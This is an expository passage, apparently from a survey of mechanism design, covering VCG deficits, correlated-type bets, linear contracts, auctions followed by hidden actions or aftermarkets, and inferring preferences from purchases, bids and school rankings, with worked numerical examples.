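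This larger family includes the first-price auction in the symmetrical example and the balanced payments of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, which here also deter double deviations. To use either, the designer must know the probabilities or rely on the bidders to know them. Only the VCG mechanisms in the family require no such knowledge, so only they work for all costs and probabilities, which is the case Hatfield and colleagues studied.

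### The price in deficits

In the painting example, pure-VCG gives Ana the painting and Ben 10 in cash, which the designer has to provide. The fee could cover this, but only if agents are willing to pay it.

How much the designer can charge depends on when agents can withdraw. Ignoring investment costs, suppose there are two bidders and the higher of their values is equally likely to turn out to be 0 or 20.

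- If nobody may ever end up with a loss, the fee must be zero, because an agent gets nothing from the mechanism when the highest value is 0. The designer pays out 10 on average and collects nothing.
- If agents must decide whether to join before they invest, each expects to get 10 and will pay a fee of up to 10. The designer collects 20, pays out 10 on average and keeps 10. But both bidders lose 10 whenever the highest value turns out to be 0.

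In general, if W is the total value of the efficient outcome and there are n agents, the most the designer can earn on average without ever imposing a loss is

n × (lowest possible W) − (n − 1) × (average W)

Matsushima and Noda prove that the mechanism runs a deficit whenever efficiency requires some costly investment and there is a possible state in which no outcome is worth anything to anyone. The pivot mechanism would avoid the deficit, but it would bring back the sabotage.

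In a middle case, agents can leave after learning their own types but not the others'. The designer can then break even on average if the types are independent once the actions are fixed, no agent ever places a negative value on the outcome, and each agent's average value covers the cost of investing.

The designer also has to commit to pure-VCG before the agents act. Once the investments are made, a designer who cares about revenue would rather switch to the pivot mechanism, which raises more. Agents who expect the switch will invest as though the pivot mechanism had been announced from the start.

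### Tailored payments and simple ones

If agents have only a few possible actions, many payment rules satisfy the incentive constraints, and a designer who knows the details can choose one that also raises money or balances the budget. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how a seller can capture the whole gain from a sale when buyers' types are correlated.

Their method adds a bet to each agent's payment. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a high or low value, and their values match 80% of the time. If Ana reports a low value, she receives 1 when Ben also reports low and pays 4 when he reports high. If her value is low, she breaks even on average, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. If it is high and she lies, she loses 3 on average, since 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3. A similar bet covers reports of a high value. By raising the stakes, the designer can make any lie unprofitable while honest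 bidders still break even on the bets on average.

The bet is safe only if Ana cannot change the odds. Suppose she can make the two values match 90% of the time, perhaps by hiring the same appraiser as Ben. She then gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average while still reporting honestly. With stakes a hundred times as high, she would spend up to 50 on making her value resemble Ben's, though the resemblance itself may be worth nothing to anyone. In the theorem's terms, the extra charge averages zero at the intended action, but its average changes if she takes a different one.

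In 2008, Ichiro Obara studied how well the method works when agents take hidden actions before reporting. If the number of possible actions is finite, the designer can have agents choose among them at random and then report both their action and their type. The random choices create a relationship between one agent's private information and another's, and the designer can base bets on it. Matsushima and Noda object that this requires extremely large payments and very detailed knowledge of the possible actions and their effects.

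Complicated payments have the same weakness in contracts between one employer and one worker. Under a bonus for selling 100 units, a salesperson who has already sold 100 may stop working, and one who is far behind may give up. A constant payment per unit gives the same reason to work every day. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that the best contract can be simple when the worker has many choices. In their model, output builds up over time and the worker can adjust effort along the way, and they proved that the best contract is linear in total output.

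Gabriel Carroll derived linear contracts in a different way in 2014. In his model, the employer knows some of the worker's possible actions, suspects there are others, and wants the contract with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose the worker is known to have a method that produces 100 at a cost of 25. If the employer offers half of the output, this method leaves the worker 25 after the cost. If the worker prefers some unknown method, their half of its average output must be at least 25, so the employer's half must be at least 25 too.

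A bonus can give the employer the same profit under the known method but guarantee nothing. Suppose the employer instead pays 50 for any output of at least 50. The known method still gives the worker 25 and leaves the employer 50. But a worker who also has a free way to produce exactly 50 will use it and earn 50, which leaves the employer with nothing.

For a share α of the output, the same reasoning guarantees the employer

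(1 − α)(100 − 25/α)

which is largest at α = ½. Carroll proved that no contract of any other shape guarantees more.

Pure-VCG protects the designer in much the same way, by tying each agent's reward to the designer's own goal. But Carroll's employer wants profit and so gives away only part of the output, while a designer who wants efficiency can give each agent the full total value and try to recover the money through fees.

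Matsushima and Noda suggest that a designer who cannot afford pure-VCG can study what the agents are able to do and exclude any actions the agents are unlikely to notice. Otherwise, the designer can use the pivot mechanism and accept some bad investments, or accept some bad decisions in return for better investments. They leave open how best to trade off the quality of decisions against the quality of investments.

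## Hidden actions taken after the decision

A firm that wins a spectrum licence still has to build a network, set prices and compete with the other licence holders for customers. The government that ran the auction does not control these actions, but they determine what the licence is worth. In *Implementation with Ex Post Hidden Actions*, Koch points out that economists usually treat a mechanism as a closed system, in which agents affect one another only through their reports. A licence auction is not closed, because each winner's profit depends on what the other winners do later.

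### Paying to keep a rival out

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 4 per unit, and the market price is 10 minus their total output. Each firm chooses its output without seeing the other's, as in Cournot's model. If a firm's unit cost is c and its rival produces r, its most profitable output is (10 − c − r)/2. When both firms choose this way, a firm with cost c whose rival has cost d produces (10 − 2c + d)/3 units and earns the square of that number. With both costs at 4, each firm produces 2 units and earns 4.

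Suppose an inventor auctions a patent that would cut its owner's unit cost to 1. The owner would earn 16 and the other firm 1. If a firm thinks the inventor will otherwise keep the patent, in which case the firm earns 4, winning is worth 16 − 4 = 12. If it thinks its rival will otherwise get the patent, winning is worth 16 − 1 = 15. The firm can't put a single value on the patent without guessing what happens if it loses.

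Jehiel and Moldovanu (2000), in *Auctions with Downstream Interaction among Buyers*, study this problem when each firm privately knows how far the patent would cut its own costs. In a second-price auction that always ends in a sale, each firm bids its gain from winning plus the loss it would suffer if a rival with the same cost reduction won. This is because a small change in a firm's bid affects the outcome only when the rival's bid is close to it, and in equilibrium such a rival has nearly the same cost reduction. They cite a 1997 report in *The Economist* about aircraft engine makers who were willing to lose money on an order from Singapore Airlines because failing to get it would hurt them in later deals.

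A seller can profit from bidders' fear that a rival will win. Suppose two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bidder loses ½ if the other wins. If the seller values the object at ¼, a sale increases total value only if the buyer's value is above ¾. But the seller earns most by setting no minimum price and selling every time. If there were a minimum price, bidders with low values would stop bidding, because the rival might not buy either.

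The effect reverses when two firms bid to take over a third. Before the takeover, all three firms have a unit cost of 4 and each earns 2.25. If the takeover cuts the buyer's cost to 3, the buyer earns 7.1 and the losing bidder earns 2.8, because it has one fewer competitor. Each bidder would like the other to pay for the merger, so both bid less than their own gain.

### Truthfulness when a game follows

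Koch's model covers any number of agents, decisions and later actions. Events happen in this order:

1. Each agent reports a type.
2. The designer makes the decision.
3. The agents make or receive payments, which depend only on the reports.
4. Everyone learns everyone's true type, and each agent takes a hidden action.
5. The agents receive their payoffs.

Koch assumes that the agents' actions form a Nash equilibrium, in which each is a best reply to the others. The designer doesn't recommend actions, unlike the mediator in Myerson's model. A decision rule is truthful if some payments make honesty at least as good as any lie that changes the decision, whichever Nash equilibria follow the honest report and the lie.

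Koch calls this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, but under the definition the other agents report their types truthfully, so it is ex post incentive compatibility in this report's terms.

Step 4 is a strong assumption. Koch suggests two settings where it might hold. The agents may have known one another's types all along, as in a small industry where only the government is uninformed, or the types may become known soon after the decision, before the agents act. Jehiel and Moldovanu similarly assume that the firms' new costs become known after the sale.

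### Nash monotonicity

Fix the other agents' types, and suppose for now that each decision leads to a single equilibrium. Let w(a, s) be what an agent of type s earns in the equilibrium that follows decision a, before payments. Suppose type s should get decision a and type t should get decision b. Decision a can cost at most w(a, s) − w(b, s) more than decision b, or type s would lie. It must cost at least w(a, t) − w(b, t) more, or type t would lie. Truthful payments therefore require

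w(a, s) − w(b, s) ≥ w(a, t) − w(b, t)

Koch calls this condition Nash monotonicity. It applies the pairwise check for hidden preferences, but replaces each value with the agent's equilibrium payoff in the later game. If an agent lies about its type, its payoff still comes from the equilibrium for the true types, because the other agents will know those types when they act.

Passing this check is not always enough, for the same reason that pairwise checks failed in the earlier example with three types and three outcomes. Koch proves that it is enough for auctions of identical items under these conditions:

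- Each agent can win at most one item.
- Given the others' reports, an agent's report decides only whether that agent wins, so it can't also change who the other winners are.
- Every agent does at least as well by winning as by losing.

The proof works because only one price matters for each agent, the difference between what they pay if they win and what they pay if they lose. Every type that should win sets an upper limit on this price, and every type that should lose sets a lower limit. Nash monotonicity means that no lower limit is above any upper limit, so some price satisfies them all. The result needs no other assumption about types or actions. Koch also proves that the condition is sufficient when there are more outcomes than winning and losing, if the agents rank the outcomes in a known order and every type consistent with that order is possible.

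### Licensing the two cheapest producers

Koch applies the result to the allocation of two oil-drilling licences among three firms, whose unit costs are 1, 2 and 4. The price of oil is again 10 minus total output. The winners then choose their outputs as in Cournot's model.

A government that licenses the two firms with the lowest costs can get firms to report their costs honestly. A firm's profit always falls as its own cost rises, so the types that should win gain more from a licence than the types that should lose. The right price for a licence is the profit the firm would earn if its cost were just low enough to win.

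| Firm | Unit cost | Highest winning cost | Price of a licence | Profit with a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

Firms 1 and 2 prefer to buy at these prices, and firm 3 prefers not to. Koch's own payment rule gives winners their licences for free and pays the losers instead, so firm 3 would receive 5.4. The incentives are the same because the difference in payment between winning and losing is the same.

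These prices depend on the other firms being honest. Suppose firm 1 claims a cost of 1 when its true cost is 3, and firm 2's cost is 4.5. If firm 2 is honest, it loses the licence to firm 3. If it claims a cost below 4, it pays 1.0 for a licence and earns 1.8 because firm 1 is a weaker rival than expected, so honesty is not a dominant strategy.

### Maximising industry profit

The government might instead want to give the licences to the pair of firms that will earn the most in total. Koch shows that no payments can make this rule truthful.

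| Licence holders | Their unit costs | Their profits | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 11.1 and 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Firms 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 16.0 and 1.0 | 17.0 |
| Firms 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 11.1 and 1.8 | 12.9 |
| Firms 1 and 3, if firm 3's cost were 3 | 1 and 3 | 13.4 and 2.8 | 16.2 |

Firm 3 should get a licence if its cost is 4, because 17.0 is more than 16.6, but not if its cost is 3, because 16.2 is less than 16.6. If its cost is 4, it will buy the licence only at a price of at most 1.0. If its cost is 3, it could claim a cost of 4 and earn 2.8, so the price must be at least 2.8 to stop it from lying. No price meets both conditions.

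The rule favours firm 3, the weaker firm, because it leaves most of the market to firm 1. Firm 3 produces only 1 unit at a cost of 4, so firm 1 can produce more and sell it at a higher price. Firm 1 earns 4.9 more than it would against firm 2, while firm 3 earns only 4.4 less than firm 2 would. At a cost of 3, firm 3 would be strong enough to push the price down but still less efficient than firm 2. With firms 1 and 2 as they are, firm 3 should get a licence only if its cost is below 2 or above 3.6. At a cost of 5.5, it would produce nothing, and firm 1 would have a monopoly.

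The rule Koch calls welfare-maximising counts only the firms' welfare. Licensing firms 1 and 3 raises the price of oil from 4.33 to 5, and consumers lose much more than the firms gain. The truthful rule, which picks the two cheapest producers, is also best for consumers, since total output is highest when costs are lowest.

A firm can exploit this under the pivot mechanism, a VCG mechanism that aims to maximise total profit. Suppose firm 3's cost is 3 but it claims 5. The mechanism calculates that firm 1 will earn 18.8 against a rival with that cost, 2.2 more than firms 1 and 2 would have earned together. It therefore gives firm 3 a licence and pays it 2.2. Firm 3 then produces at its true cost and earns another 2.8, while firm 1 earns only 13.4.

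Setting the payments after the firms' accounts are available, as in Mezzetti's two-stage mechanism, would expose the false forecast. But if each firm were paid more when its rival's actual profit was higher, both would have a reason to produce less, so the payments would change how they compete.

If the later game has a single equilibrium, each firm's profit depends only on all the firms' costs. The hidden outputs then need no separate treatment, and the problem becomes one of interdependent values, where the earlier impossibility results suggest that efficient rules will often fail. *When Can Auctions Maximize Post-Auction Welfare?* (Kasberger, 2023) studies licences that reduce firms' costs in the later market. With three or more firms, the VCG auction maximises consumer surplus in dominant strategies if and only if it also maximises the firms' surplus in dominant strategies. When it does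 not maximise consumer surplus, an auction that caps the number of licences each firm can win can do so, though this may reduce the firms' surplus.

### When more than one equilibrium can follow

Koch requires truthful reporting to be in each agent's interest whichever equilibrium follows, which becomes demanding when there are several equilibria. Suppose two licence holders each choose between an old and a new technical standard, and each wants to match the other. A strong firm earns 5 if both choose the new standard and 3 if both choose the old one. A weak firm earns 4 and 2 respectively. Only strong firms should get licences.

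If everyone knows that the firms will settle on the new standard, any price between 4 and 5 works. If they will settle on the old one, any price between 2 and 3 works. If either could happen, the price must be at most 3 to protect an honest strong firm from a loss and at least 4 to keep a weak firm from gaining by lying, so no price works. The designer has to know which equilibrium to expect or find a way to influence it.

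The auction itself can also have several equilibria. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's model, suppose again that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each bidder loses ½ if the other wins, and that the seller sets a minimum price of 0.3. In one equilibrium, everyone bids their value plus ½ and the object always sells. In another, bidders with values below 0.3 bid nothing. These low-value bidders bid in the first equilibrium because the other bidder would win if they didn't, but in the second they can stay out without losing ½ if the other bidder's value is also low.

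### When types stay private

Suppose instead that the firms do not learn one another's costs. The government licenses the two lowest-cost oil producers at the prices above and publishes the reports, and each firm believes them. Firm 2 pays 1.0 for any reported cost below 4. If it reports its true cost of 2, it earns 5.4. If it reports a cost of 0, firm 1 expects it to produce more oil and cuts its own output, so firm 2 earns 7.1 and truthful reporting is no longer optimal at these prices.

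Koch acknowledges that if types stayed private, truthful rules would have to meet a much stronger condition than Nash monotonicity, and doubts that the positive results would still hold. Other economists have studied such cases by asking what a designer should reveal after an auction.

A designer can sometimes charge for a good reputation. Suppose an entrant with a unit cost of 1 or 4 will compete with an incumbent whose cost is 4.

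| Entrant's true cost | Profit if the incumbent believes it is 1 | Profit if the incumbent believes it is 4 | Value of seeming cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 4 | 2.25 |

Both types of entrant want the incumbent to think their costs are low, but the low-cost type produces more and so gains more when the incumbent cuts its output. If the licence costs 3 more for an entrant that reports a cost of 1, both types report honestly, even though the designer shows the incumbent their reports.

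Zhang (2015), in *Optimal Mechanism Design with Aftermarket Interactions*, derives the revenue-maximising way to sell to entrants in this kind of market. The seller fully reveals the winner's cost, and can do so through the payment. With several similar entrants, a first-price auction with a minimum price and a published winning bid is optimal. With a single entrant, one fixed price is never optimal, because it doesn't let a lower-cost firm pay more to show that its costs are low.

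The seller earns strictly less than if it could dictate the entrant's output, even though everyone is risk-neutral. In the regulation model, hidden effort caused no separate loss because the regulator could infer it from the accounts. Here, a seller who controlled output could commit the entrant to producing more, which would make the incumbent produce less.

Goeree (2003), in *Bidding for the Future*, finds that bidders also bid more when they want to exaggerate their strength to later rivals. The effect is greatest in second-price auctions, where they bid above their values. A winner who bids higher in such an auction sends a stronger signal without paying more, whereas in a first-price auction the winner pays the higher bid.

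### Resale and the cutoff rule

Getting agents to reveal their types is harder when the winner may resell. Suppose a single agent values an object at 4 or 8, and with probability ½ an outsider who values it at 12 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the outsider sees the agent's report and believes it, they offer exactly the reported value. An agent with a value of 8 ends up with 8 whether they report honestly or claim 4, because they would turn down an offer of 4. An agent with a value of 4 gets 4 by reporting honestly, but ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6 by claiming 8.

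The low-value type gains more than the high-value type from seeming to have a high value, the opposite of the entrant's case. If both types always get the object and the seller reveals their reports, no payments can make them report honestly. To reveal the reports and keep them honest, the seller must withhold the object from the low-value type at least half the time.

*Mechanism Design with Aftermarkets* (Dworczak, 2020) identifies rules that avoid this problem. Under a cutoff rule, an agent wins if their report is at least some threshold, which may be random or may depend on the others' reports. The designer's later announcement about the winner can depend on that threshold but not on the winner's own report. In a second-price auction, the threshold is the second-highest bid. If Ana beats Ben's bid of 8 and the seller announces the price, outsiders learn that the painting is worth at least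 8 to her, and they would have learned the same from any other winning bid she made. A first-price auction in which the seller announces the price is not a cutoff rule, because the price is Ana's own bid. It becomes one if the seller keeps the winning bid secret.

Dworczak proves that cutoff rules are the only ones that payments can always make truthful, whatever the aftermarket and the probabilities of the types. He assumes that, for any given belief of the outsiders, a higher type gains at least as much from winning as a lower type does. For each possible announcement s, let π(s | θ) be the probability of that announcement if type θ wins, and x(θ) the probability that type θ wins. With the others' reports fixed, a rule is a cutoff rule exactly when

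π(s | θ) x(θ) never falls as θ rises, for every s

This is enough because we can treat "the object with announcement s" as a separate good for each s. A higher type values each of these goods at least as much as a lower type does and is at least as likely to get it, so each good has a truthful price schedule. Adding the schedules gives truthful payments for the whole rule.

Rules other than cutoff rules can still work in particular aftermarkets. For example, Zhang's first-price auction with a published winning bid is truthful in effect because low-cost firms in that market gain the most from appearing to have low costs.

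A designer using a cutoff rule with a single agent does best to announce only the sale itself, whatever the designer's goal. A further announcement can help when there are several agents. An efficient auction fixes the threshold at the highest rival bid, so the designer can no longer choose the threshold's distribution and may need a further announcement to shape outsiders' beliefs.

In Dworczak's model, the winner deals only with people who did not bid. Resale among bidders is more complicated, because they also use the auction to learn about one another. As Dworczak notes, Gabriel Carroll and Ilya Segal assumed in 2019 that the seller doesn't know how the bidders will bargain over resale, and looked for the auction that raises the most revenue in the worst case.

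The seller may also act after the auction. In *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026), the seller and the winner each choose an effort once the auction ends. The seller commits to the auction rules but not to her own later effort, which depends on what she learns about the winner from the bids. A bidder therefore has to consider how a bid will affect the seller's effort.

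### When outsiders can see the payments

Even if the designer announces nothing, outsiders may see what people paid. Suppose a seller wants to charge the winner 8 if their value is high and 5 if it is low, without revealing which it is. If the payment is public, outsiders can infer the winner's type from it.

Bos and Pollrich (2026) show in *Signaling via Money* that the designer can nearly always hide the type from outsiders. In this example, the winner pays 6 in 99% of cases, whatever their type. In the remaining 1%, the high type pays 206 and the low type receives 94, which keeps their average payments at 8 and 5. Outsiders learn the winner's type only in that 1% of cases. If the designer wants to announce something, it can assign a different usual payment to each announcement.

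Bos and Pollrich prove that this method can come as close as desired to any outcome the designer could achieve with hidden payments. Agents may still gain slightly by lying, because the rare settlement affects what outsiders believe, but the designer can make this gain as small as desired by making settlements rarer. The result requires that payments affect the aftermarket only by changing beliefs about the agents' types.

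Rarer settlements also have to be larger. At a settlement probability of 0.1%, the high type would owe 2,006. If agents can't pay such sums, the designer has to settle more often and reveal more. Bos and Pollrich do not determine when capped payments can come arbitrarily close to the hidden-payment result.

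## Working out preferences from observed behaviour

In the last section, outsiders worked out a winner's type from what the winner paid. A designer can similarly infer preferences from shopping records, old bids or lists of preferred schools, without asking anyone. The starting point is revealed preference, the inference that a person liked the option they chose at least as much as any affordable option they passed over.

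### Testing purchases for consistency

Suppose Ana buys bread and cheese. When a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, she buys 1 loaf and 2 cheeses. When a loaf costs 2 and a cheese costs 1, she buys 2 loaves and 1 cheese. She spends 5 each time.

At the first prices, the second bundle would have cost 4. Ana could have bought it and spent the remaining 1 on more food, so if she always prefers more food to less, she must strictly prefer the first bundle. At the second prices, the first bundle would have cost 4, so by the same reasoning she must strictly prefer the second. No fixed preference of this kind explains both purchases.

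Suppose instead that she had bought the two bundles the other way round. Each would have cost 4 when she bought it, and the other would have cost 5, so her choices would be consistent. We can also use these purchases to predict what she will buy at other prices. Suppose both prices become 1 and Ana has 3 to spend. Any bundle that now costs 3 and has more than 2 loaves, such as 3 loaves and no cheese, would have cost less than 4 at the first prices. She chose 2 loaves and 1 cheese over it then, and she can still afford them. The same argument at the second prices rules out fewer than 1 loaf, so she will buy between 1 and 2 loaves.

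Sydney Afriat turned this reasoning into a general test in 1967. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets it out for N observations. Let αₖ be the list of prices in observation k and βₖ the bundle bought. The extra money that bundle s would have cost in observation k is

aₖₛ = αₖ · (βₛ − βₖ)

If aₖₛ is zero or negative, the person could have afforded bundle s and chose bundle k. Afriat's theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

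- Some utility function that rises with the amount of every good explains all the purchases.
- No chain of purchases leads back to its start with a contradiction. If a₁₂ ≤ 0, a₂₃ ≤ 0 and so on up to aₙ₁ ≤ 0, then all of these are exactly zero.
- There are numbers φₖ and λₖ > 0 such that φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖaₖₛ for every pair of observations.

In the third condition, φₖ is the utility of bundle k and λₖ is the value of one more unit of money in observation k. In Ana's original purchases, a₁₂ and a₂₁ are both −1, so the inequalities require φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

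If the numbers exist, they yield a utility function that fits the data:

U(β) = minₖ [φₖ + λₖαₖ · (β − βₖ)]

This function is concave, so we can never tell from a finite set of purchases that someone's preferences are not concave. A computer can run the chain test in about N³ steps. Real shoppers often fail it narrowly, so Afriat later proposed measuring how much of their budget they would have to be wasting for their choices to be consistent. Ana's contradiction disappears if we allow her to waste a fifth of her budget, because the bundle she passed over cost 4 of the 5 she spent.

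### Why finding truthful prices is a similar problem

Under quasi-linear utility, an extra unit of money is always worth the same, so every λₖ equals 1. Adding Afriat's inequalities around any cycle of observations then cancels the φ terms and leaves

Σₖ αₖ · (βₖ₊₁ − βₖ) ≥ 0

This is cyclic monotonicity, the condition that no chain of misreports adds up to a gain. The two conditions match if the shopper in observation k is treated as a type who values any bundle β at −αₖ · β, the negative of its cost. The truthful price of bundle k is then −φₖ. A mechanism designer knows each type's values for the outcomes and looks for prices, while an analyst knows the prices and looks for utilities. The same construction solves both problems. Rochet set each type's truthful price to the largest total gain over all chains of misreports leading to that type, and the analyst can set φₛ to the smallest total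 extra cost over all chains leading to observation s.

Afriat's test is looser than cyclic monotonicity because λₖ, the marginal utility of money, can vary between observations. Suppose Ben buys 3 bottles of wine at a price of 1 and, after a pay rise, 4 bottles at a price of 2. The sum around the cycle is 1 × (4 − 3) + 2 × (3 − 4) = −1, so he fails cyclic monotonicity. Under quasi-linear utility, the fourth bottle would have been worth at most 1 to him before the rise and at least 2 after it. He passes Afriat's test because he could not afford a fourth bottle on his old budget of 3. Afriat's inequalities then require only that money was worth at least twice as much to him before the rise.

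### From bids to values

The result of a bid, unlike that of a shopper's purchase, depends partly on rivals' bids, so a bid reflects both the bidder's value and her beliefs about her rivals. Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong showed in 2000 how to separate the two in a first-price auction.

Let G(b) be the probability that a bid of b beats every rival, and g(b) the rate at which this probability rises with b. A bidder with value v who bids b expects to gain (v − b)G(b). If she raises her bid by a tiny amount ε, she wins more often, which is worth (v − b)g(b)ε, but she also pays ε more whenever she wins, which costs G(b)ε. At her best bid these two effects cancel, so

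v = b + G(b)/g(b)

The analyst can't see v, but everything on the right-hand side comes from the bids. In equilibrium the bidders' beliefs about their rivals match how the rivals really bid, so a record of past bids can stand in for those beliefs. If there are N similar bidders who bid independently, with a share H(b) of bids below b and a density h(b) of bids at b, the formula becomes

v = b + H(b) / [(N − 1)h(b)]

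In the earlier example, two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 20 and each bids half their value. The analyst sees only bids spread evenly from 0 to 10. Then H(b) is b/10 and h(b) is 1/10, so their ratio is b and the formula gives v = 2b. Ana bid 5, so her value is 10. The analyst did not need to know how the values were distributed or that bidders were halving them. A seller who has recovered the distribution can then calculate the best minimum price, which is 10 here.

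A bidder with a higher value should bid more, so if the formula assigns a lower value to a higher bid, the bidders cannot have been behaving as the model assumes. But some assumptions cannot be tested with this kind of data, however much of it there is. If bidders dislike risk and care about the square root of their gain, the formula becomes v = b + G(b)/(2g(b)), and a bid of 5 implies a value of only 7.50. Bids spread evenly from 0 to 10 fit risk-neutral bidders with values up to 20 and risk-averse bidders with values up to 15 equally well. Auctions with three bidders from the same population would distinguish the two, because the highest bids would reach 13.33 if bidders were risk-neutral and 12 if they were risk-averse.

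### Working backwards from an equilibrium

The auction is one case of inverse game theory, the general problem of finding payoffs that make the players' observed play an equilibrium. Ordinary game theory works in the other direction, using the payoffs to predict play.

Inferring preferences from play needs some restriction to be meaningful. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, point out that a game in which everyone always gets zero makes any play an equilibrium. One remedy is to require strict equilibria, in which each player would lose by changing their action. Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*, use this requirement to study what an analyst can infer from each player's available options and choices.

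Some records of play are inconsistent with every possible game. Suppose Ana chooses between "top" and "bottom" twice. The first time, Ben can play "left" or "right", and he plays "left" while Ana plays "top". The second time, Ben can only play "left", and Ana plays "bottom". No fixed payoffs make both of her choices strictly best, because she had the same options against the same action. If Ben had played "right" the second time, there would be no contradiction, since Ana's best action may depend on his.

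Even a consistent record of play can reveal little about the players' interests. Barman and colleagues consider records in which any two sets of available options are either nested or do not overlap, and each set has one equilibrium outcome. They prove that if any game explains such a record, some zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, explains it too. An analyst who sees two close allies produce such a record therefore cannot rule out that they are opponents. The analyst can rule it out if the same options lead to different outcomes at different times. For example, if the two sometimes both drive on the left and sometimes both on the right, these outcomes cannot both be strict equilibria of a zero-sum game.

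Another remedy is to assume a formula for the payoffs that leaves only a few numbers unknown. Take two oil firms from the previous section, where the price is 10 minus total output and each firm has an unknown unit cost. Suppose they produce 4 and 1. If the first firm's cost is c, it earns 4 × (5 − c), and the most it could earn against an output of 1 is (9 − c)²/4. The difference is its regret, which simplifies to

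(c − 1)²/4

The regret is zero only at c = 1, so the firm's cost must be 1. If the cost were 3, the firm would earn 8 by producing 4 and could have earned 9 by producing 3. The same calculation gives the second firm a cost of 4.

Goktas and colleagues generalise this with a two-part algorithm. One part finds the deviations that would gain the players most under the current payoff numbers, and the other adjusts those numbers to make this gain, called regret, as small as possible. Regret is convex in the payoff numbers here, so a computer can find a solution in polynomial time. The method covers games with finitely many actions and many with continuous actions, and they extend it to games that unfold over time.

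Inferring payoffs from observed play can be easier than predicting play from payoffs. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, because the algorithm must search over what both players do. In the inverse problem, the play is already known. But Barman and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether any payoffs make the observed play the *only* equilibrium.

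### What a list of schools reveals

Many cities ask families to rank schools and then assign places by a fixed rule. No money changes hands, so these lists are the main evidence of what families want. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) surveys methods for inferring preferences from the lists, which differ depending on the assignment rule.

Under immediate acceptance, each school first admits students who ranked it first. A student who tries for a popular school and fails may find her second choice already full, so she may do better to rank a safer school first. In 2018, Nikhil Agarwal and Paulo Somaini proposed treating each possible list as a lottery over schools. Let uᵢ be student i's values for the schools and Lᵣ her chances of getting each school if she submits list R. In their model, she submits the list with the highest uᵢ · Lᵣ.

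Suppose listing school A first gives a family a 30% chance of A and otherwise a place at C, while listing B first guarantees B. A family that lists B first reveals only that B is worth at least 30% as much to them as A, with both values measured relative to C, so they may well prefer A.

Comparing families with different chances of admission narrows the range of preferences that could explain their choices. Suppose families living far from A have a 30% chance of getting in, and similar families living nearby have an 80% chance. If 60% of the distant families list B first but only 25% of the nearby ones do, then 35% of families value B at between 30% and 80% of A. This works only if living near A is unrelated to liking it, which is doubtful when parents choose their homes with schools in mind.

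Agarwal and Somaini first estimate admission chances by repeatedly drawing random samples of the submitted lists and running the assignment rule on each. They then look for the distribution of values that makes the observed lists most likely. Even 10 schools allow almost 9.9 million possible lists, so researchers who apply the method to large cities have to simplify their model of how families choose. A common shortcut is to assume that a family's chances at one school are independent of whether another school rejects it. A family can then build its best list by adding one school at a time.

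Under deferred acceptance, schools hold applicants provisionally and drop those with the lowest priority as others apply. Applying to a popular school first does not hurt a student's chances elsewhere, so honest ranking is a dominant strategy for students who can freely list every school. The submitted lists may still not reflect true preferences, because families may leave out schools they think they cannot get into, and many cities cap list length.

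Suppose four schools admit students by exam score, with cutoffs of 0.2 at school *a*, 0.4 at *b*, 0.6 at *c* and 0.8 at *d*. A student with a score of 0.7 submits the list (*b*, *a*) and gets into *b*.

| Assumption | What the analyst infers |
|---|---|
| She ranked her favourite schools honestly and left out those she likes less | She prefers *b* to *a*, and *a* to both *c* and *d* |
| She ended up at her favourite among the schools that would have admitted her | She prefers *b* to *a* and *c* |
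| She ranked the schools on her list in their true order | She prefers *b* to *a* |

If her real favourite is *d* and she left it out because she thought she had no chance of getting in, the first inference is wrong and the other two are right. Gabrielle Fack, Julien Grenet and YingHua He argued in 2019 for the second assumption when students know their own scores. They proved that in large markets, where cutoffs are easier to predict, nearly every student ends up at their favourite among the schools open to them, even if many lists are incomplete.

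Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and He later showed that this remains true if students make mistakes that do them little harm. In their simulations, analysts who assumed that families would submit the same lists after a policy change mispredicted the outcome 40% of the time, while those who estimated preferences from the final placements did so less than 5% of the time.

Using only the final placement discards information, because it doesn't show how the student ranks schools she could not have attended. A lottery can recover some of this information. Suppose the student's priority depends on a single random draw, and the cutoffs are highest at *a*, then *b*, then *c*. If she lists *b* and *c* but not *a*, she must prefer *b* to *a*, because with a good draw she could have attended either.

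### What behaviour leaves open

Afriat's theorem recovers only an order of preference, because if U explains a shopper's purchases, so does any increasing function of U, such as U³. Models of school choice recover more, because they assume a form for the random part of each family's taste, but analysts still have to fix an origin and a unit. They often set the value of a reference option to zero and measure the rest in distance. If Ana would travel 3 km further for school A than for school B, and Ben 1 km further, the place at A may not matter more to Ana, since she may simply have a car. A designer can count how many families prefer one assignment to another, but has no grounds for adding up their gains.

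Auctions avoid this problem if utility is quasi-linear, because utility can then be measured in money. The zero point still depends on what the bidder expects to happen if she loses. In the earlier patent auction, for example, a firm would pay more if it thought its rival would otherwise get the patent.

Observed choices also give little information about options nobody had. If Ana could buy only bread and cheese, her purchases do not show how much she would like wine. School-choice models predict demand for a new school from features such as distance and test scores. But families also respond to things the analyst cannot measure, such as discipline, and the analyst has to guess these for a school that has not opened.

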